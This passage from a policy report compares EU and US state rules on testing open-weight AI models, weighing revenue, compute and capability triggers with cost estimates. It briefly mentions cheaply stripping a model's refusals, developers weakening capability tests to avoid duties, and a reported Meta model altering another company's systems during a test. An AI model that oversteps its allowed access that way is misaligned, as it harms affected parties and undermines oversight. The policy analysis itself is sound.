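Below that level, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source exemption removes most of the documentation duties. The exemption doesn't change who must test, because ordinary general-purpose models have no testing duty and the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

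Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify for the exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses it by charging for commercial use or by collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is strictly for security. The Apertus project, which asks downloaders for contact details, might have to show that it collects them for security. BLOOM could also lose the exemption because its licence prohibits certain uses.

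### What three American states require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template. All three apply to "frontier developers", whose models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They add duties for "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

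Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, on matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. The developer must also report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and summarise the results of its assessments with each release.

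A company that promises a test in its framework therefore has to run it. But each company chooses its own tests and danger levels, and the laws set no minimum. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a shift from self-reporting to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and has proper internal controls, and doesn't have to test the model, so a company could pass by faithfully carrying out weak tests.

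The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. The exemption matters little for now, because even the largest Apertus model used about a sixteenth of the compute that would bring it under the law.

| Law | Trigger | Duty to test | Main duties to disclose or undergo audit |
|---|---|---|---|
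| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Incident reports and documentation |
| EU AI Act, other general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | None | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, with less for open-source models |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Only the tests in a large developer's own framework | Release reports, and incident reports within 15 days |
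| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Release reports, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit of large developers |

### What happens when someone modifies a model

Many small developers adapt other people's models. Under the EU rules, they take on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that if nobody knows the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

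A developer whose changes to a model pass the limit usually has duties only for those changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the developer must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

These limits make sense for a startup that trains a model to answer customers' questions, but they are far too high to cover someone who makes a model dangerous. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI imagined an attacker with $1 million worth of GPU time. At Ai2's price of $2 an hour, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed, that would buy about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is roughly a fifth of the compute someone would have to use on Inkling to become a provider under the EU rules, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

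The American state laws don't seem to cover modifiers either. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or plans to use, the required computing power to train the model. A company that fine-tunes a very large model for a few hours hasn't used that much. In practice, then, these laws could require only the original developer to test for dangerous modifications, and it has to do so before it publishes the weights.

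### Working out the compute

The rule of thumb used earlier for training compute counts only the parameters that are active for each token:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Inkling | 41 billion | About 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

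Small errors wouldn't move BLOOM across any threshold, but they could move Inkling. If Inkling had been trained on fewer than about 41 trillion tokens, it would fall below the EU's 10²⁵ line. Mistakenly counting all 975 billion of its parameters would give 2.6 × 10²⁶, which is above the American states' threshold too.

The figures in the table are minimums because the formula covers only the main training run, while the laws also include other computation. The recital on the threshold, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, includes computation for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning. The state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another nine trillion tokens of training would take the Apertus model past 10²⁵.

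Reinforcement learning can make an even bigger difference. The first stage of training for Reflection's Beam took only about a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Reflection then used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning. Each chip can do up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. If the chips averaged only 11% of that speed, Beam's total would exceed the threshold.

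### Where the triggers disagree

The table shows how each trigger would have applied to these three models and to Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, if today's rules had been in force when they came out. For capability, it uses the practical virology test from Reflection's comparison, in which the expert reference score was 21.1%.

| Model | Revenue above $500 million? | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Beats the virology experts? | Ahead of public models at release? |
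|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | No | No | No | Untested, but very unlikely | Possibly |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Unclear | No | No | No published score | No |
| Inkling | Very unlikely | Yes, narrowly | No | Yes, with 55.5% | No |
| Evo 2, larger version | Very unlikely | No | No | The test doesn't apply | Yes, in its field |

It is unclear what would count as revenue for Apertus. The project gives its model away, but ETH Zurich, which helped build it, has a budget of well over $500 million a year, and California's definitions don't settle whether public funding counts as revenue. New York and Illinois define a developer as a person, company or other nongovernmental organisation, so their laws might not cover a public university.

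Inkling meets the EU's compute trigger and the example capability trigger but not the others. A relative trigger would probably not have applied, because GLM-5.2 was already public and scored slightly higher than Inkling in virology.

Evo 2 is the most worrying case because it led its field and its main safeguard proved weak, yet it falls below both compute thresholds. The laws' definitions may also exclude it, since it generates DNA sequences instead of language and does a narrow range of tasks. A relative trigger would apply to it only if regulators compared it with other biological models.

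BLOOM shows the opposite problem. In July 2022 it was one of the largest language models that anyone could download, so a relative trigger might have required the volunteers who built it to test for weapons risks, even though the model was too weak by today's standards to justify such tests.

### Is revenue a good trigger?

Large companies can easily pay for tests. The $143,100 programme in the earlier budget would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue less than 0.03% of that revenue. A revenue threshold exempts volunteers and most universities, and companies usually know in advance whether they will meet it. It also makes sense for duties that concern the whole organisation, such as protecting employees who report problems.

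But revenue doesn't show what a developer is about to publish. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of California's threshold, yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out. Reflection has raised billions from investors, but that money doesn't count as revenue. The rule also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could release several models before its extra duties began.

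California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but wrote into the law that those companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might require new legislation.

### Is compute a better one?

Compute is the easiest of the four to plan around. A large training run takes months of preparation, and the developer must reserve chips in advance. The AI Act's recitals, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, give this as a reason for early notification, which is due within two weeks of the developer meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Outsiders can also estimate training compute if the developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as the Apertus team did.

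Training compute predicts danger poorly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about as much of it as the first large Apertus model but is far more capable. Both models fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and a threshold low enough to cover Kimi would also cover Apertus.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve and a given ability takes less compute. The EU can adjust its threshold, and California reviews its own every year, but a lower threshold would also cover more harmless models.

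Lawmakers can set different thresholds for different kinds of model, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did. Its reporting rules applied above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute for most models, but above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The larger version of Evo 2 would have exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of about 22, and the smaller version comes to almost exactly 10²³ FLOP. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note.

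### Should the law measure capability directly?

A capability trigger ties testing duties to the harm a model could do, which is what worries lawmakers. It would treat a small company and a large one alike if their models could do the same harm. It could also cover a specialised model trained with little compute, and exempt a large model that has no dangerous capabilities.

If testing duties follow capability, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires tests. The developer can't know the answer when it plans the training run, and it could avoid further duties by putting less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. Regulators therefore rely instead on easier measures. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the first criteria the Commission considers when designating a model are the number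 of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute.

A relative trigger would write the marginal-risk argument into law. It would spare nearly all the models that universities and volunteers make.

But a relative trigger lets the least careful developer set the standard. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every later model of the same strength is exempt. A developer could wait for a competitor in another country to publish first. The law would also need a fixed baseline to stop small increases from adding up.

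The state laws allow only a limited version of the argument. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another foundation model such as GLM-5.2, as evidence that its model adds nothing new.

### A cheap test for everyone

One solution to the main problem with capability triggers is to make the entry test described earlier the first stage of a legal duty. Every developer would run automated tests on a version of its model with refusals suppressed, and experts would then test only the models that came near a danger level.

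The first stage would cost more than it appears to, because every developer would have to complete it. For a model the size of Apertus 70B, automated tests that include a refusal-suppressed variant would cost about $28,000 at the prices given earlier, mostly for an engineer's time. If 500 developers ran these tests in a year, they would spend $14 million in total. Sending 30 of their models to specialists would add $93,100 per model, or $2.8 million. Screening everyone would cost five times as much as the expert tests.

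The law could reduce this cost by requiring the automated tests only above a fairly low compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower one for biological models. The threshold would then determine which developers had to run a cheap test, which is much easier than determining which models are dangerous.

### Who should set the danger level?

Under the American state laws, large developers set their own levels. This lets them use what they know about their models, but a company under pressure to release has a reason to choose a level that its model will pass. In the White House's voluntary scheme covering models' hacking abilities, the NSA sets a classified threshold, which developers can't see. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government set criteria for which open models should be tested before release.

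A public body would be better placed than a developer to set the capability threshold, but it would still have to make hard judgements. For example, a rule requiring specialist testing for every model that outperformed the virology experts would cover all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison, so it wouldn't reduce the number specialists had to test.

The level should also depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose that p is the chance that a model with a given score is dangerous, d is the chance that experts would detect this, H is the expected harm from publishing a dangerous model, and E is the cost of the expert test. If the developer withholds any model that fails, the test is worth its price when:

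p × d × H > E

The state laws count property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. If one in 100 dangerous releases caused damage of that size, H would be $10 million. With E at $93,100 and d at 80%, the test would then be worthwhile for any model with more than a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If only one in 1,000 dangerous releases caused such damage, that threshold would rise to about 12%. Nobody has measured how often dangerous releases cause damage on this scale, so experts can't work out the right danger level from test scores alone.

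The formula also leaves out some important harms. Counting deaths would justify testing at a lower level. The loss from a false alarm exceeds the price of the test if a volunteer group can't pay and abandons a harmless model that speakers of a neglected language would have used. A missed danger is harder to correct in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, which is one reason Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open models.

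### Who should pay?

A developer's size is more useful for deciding who pays for testing than who does it. Volunteers can often do the first stage with their own labour and donated computing, but the second stage, the expert test, takes money. If the law required the expert test without funding it, a false alarm in the first stage could stop a small group from publishing, while a large company could easily afford the test.

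New York's law makes large frontier developers share the cost of the office that administers it. Legislators could use the same method to fund expert tests for small developers, although the present law doesn't do so. They would also have to ensure there were enough testers, since neither government institutes nor private testers have much spare time.

### Recent proposals

Entity-based regulation would apply duties to the company as a whole instead of to each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They suggested that heavy spending on AI research and development could trigger the duties. Spending is a better trigger than revenue for well-funded startups. Reflection spends an estimated $150 million a month on rented computing, so a threshold of $1 billion a year would cover it. Entity-based regulation would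 also cover risks that arise inside a company before it releases a model. But it would miss a research institute that spent $3 million to build and publish a dangerous biological model.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, bases testing duties on how a model's capability compares with that of the best closed models. A more capable model would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. An equally capable model would go through standardised tests, and a much less capable one would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. The framework then sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones.

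This would suit a group such as the Apertus team, which could use the simplified evaluation. However, the framework is guidance for developers and would be hard to turn into law. It doesn't define "well below" the frontier numerically, and it recommends a holistic judgement that includes how well a society could withstand the harm. It also uses closed models as the reference, so whenever they improve, an open model whose ability hasn't changed falls further behind and qualifies for lighter tests, although it is no less dangerous.

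*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, would require developers to show that a model is safe enough for each level of openness. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that more advanced models should face stricter conditions, and that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. They criticise OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss because the company judged the model against other models, which they call "a moving target". A shared standard would fix that, but the article gives no test scores for each level, and a verified user could leak the weights.

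The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain with large laboratories, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return for that protection, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The think tank admits it may be hard to find models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the companies' business.

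Small developers would have no new testing duties under this plan, and they would get well-tested models to build on and a better-understood baseline for comparisons. They could also gain from the legal protection, if it covered them. Just Security points out that uncertainty about antitrust law may be an even greater obstacle for startups, which have less money for lawyers. But the plan does nothing about a dangerous model whose developer doesn't want the protection.

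Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory review before release, with both training volume and capability as triggers. A mandatory review can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that under one plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations, CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute also suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent than private ones while there are only about five frontier laboratories. That reasoning would no longer hold if the law also covered hundreds of small developers.

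### Objections from supporters of open models

Some supporters of open models fear that testing rules will protect the largest companies. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay on a personal website, argues that Anthropic already pays for evaluators and lawyers, so a legal testing requirement would turn that expense into an advantage over competitors. Customers would lose access to cheaper models. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $10 for Claude Fable 5.

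This is a good argument against making every developer pay for a full expert review, but a weaker one against requiring a cheap first test, particularly if large companies pay for the review. The essay also reports that GLM-5.2 carried out a complete hacking workflow in the author's own work, which is a reason to test such models before release.

A second objection is that caution about new abilities would keep open models permanently behind closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says that the risks of older models are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may have unfamiliar ones. Relative triggers put the most pressure on frontier models. The open letter published by Microsoft (2026) adds that closed models aren't inherently safe, since attackers can breach or misuse them. That supports testing closed models as well, but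 open ones still need testing.

The same disagreement has arisen over the exemption of open-weight models from the US government's AI risk review. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that slower and less predictable American releases would help China. But it suggests that the government publish a list of the kinds of capability that concern it, which would help small developers decide what to test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, and the article argues that there is no reason to test that version less.

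The objection about China is strongest where a law is hard to enforce abroad. New York's act covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state, wherever the developer is based. But a court in New York can collect a fine from a local startup much more easily than from a company in Beijing whose weights are already on Hugging Face.
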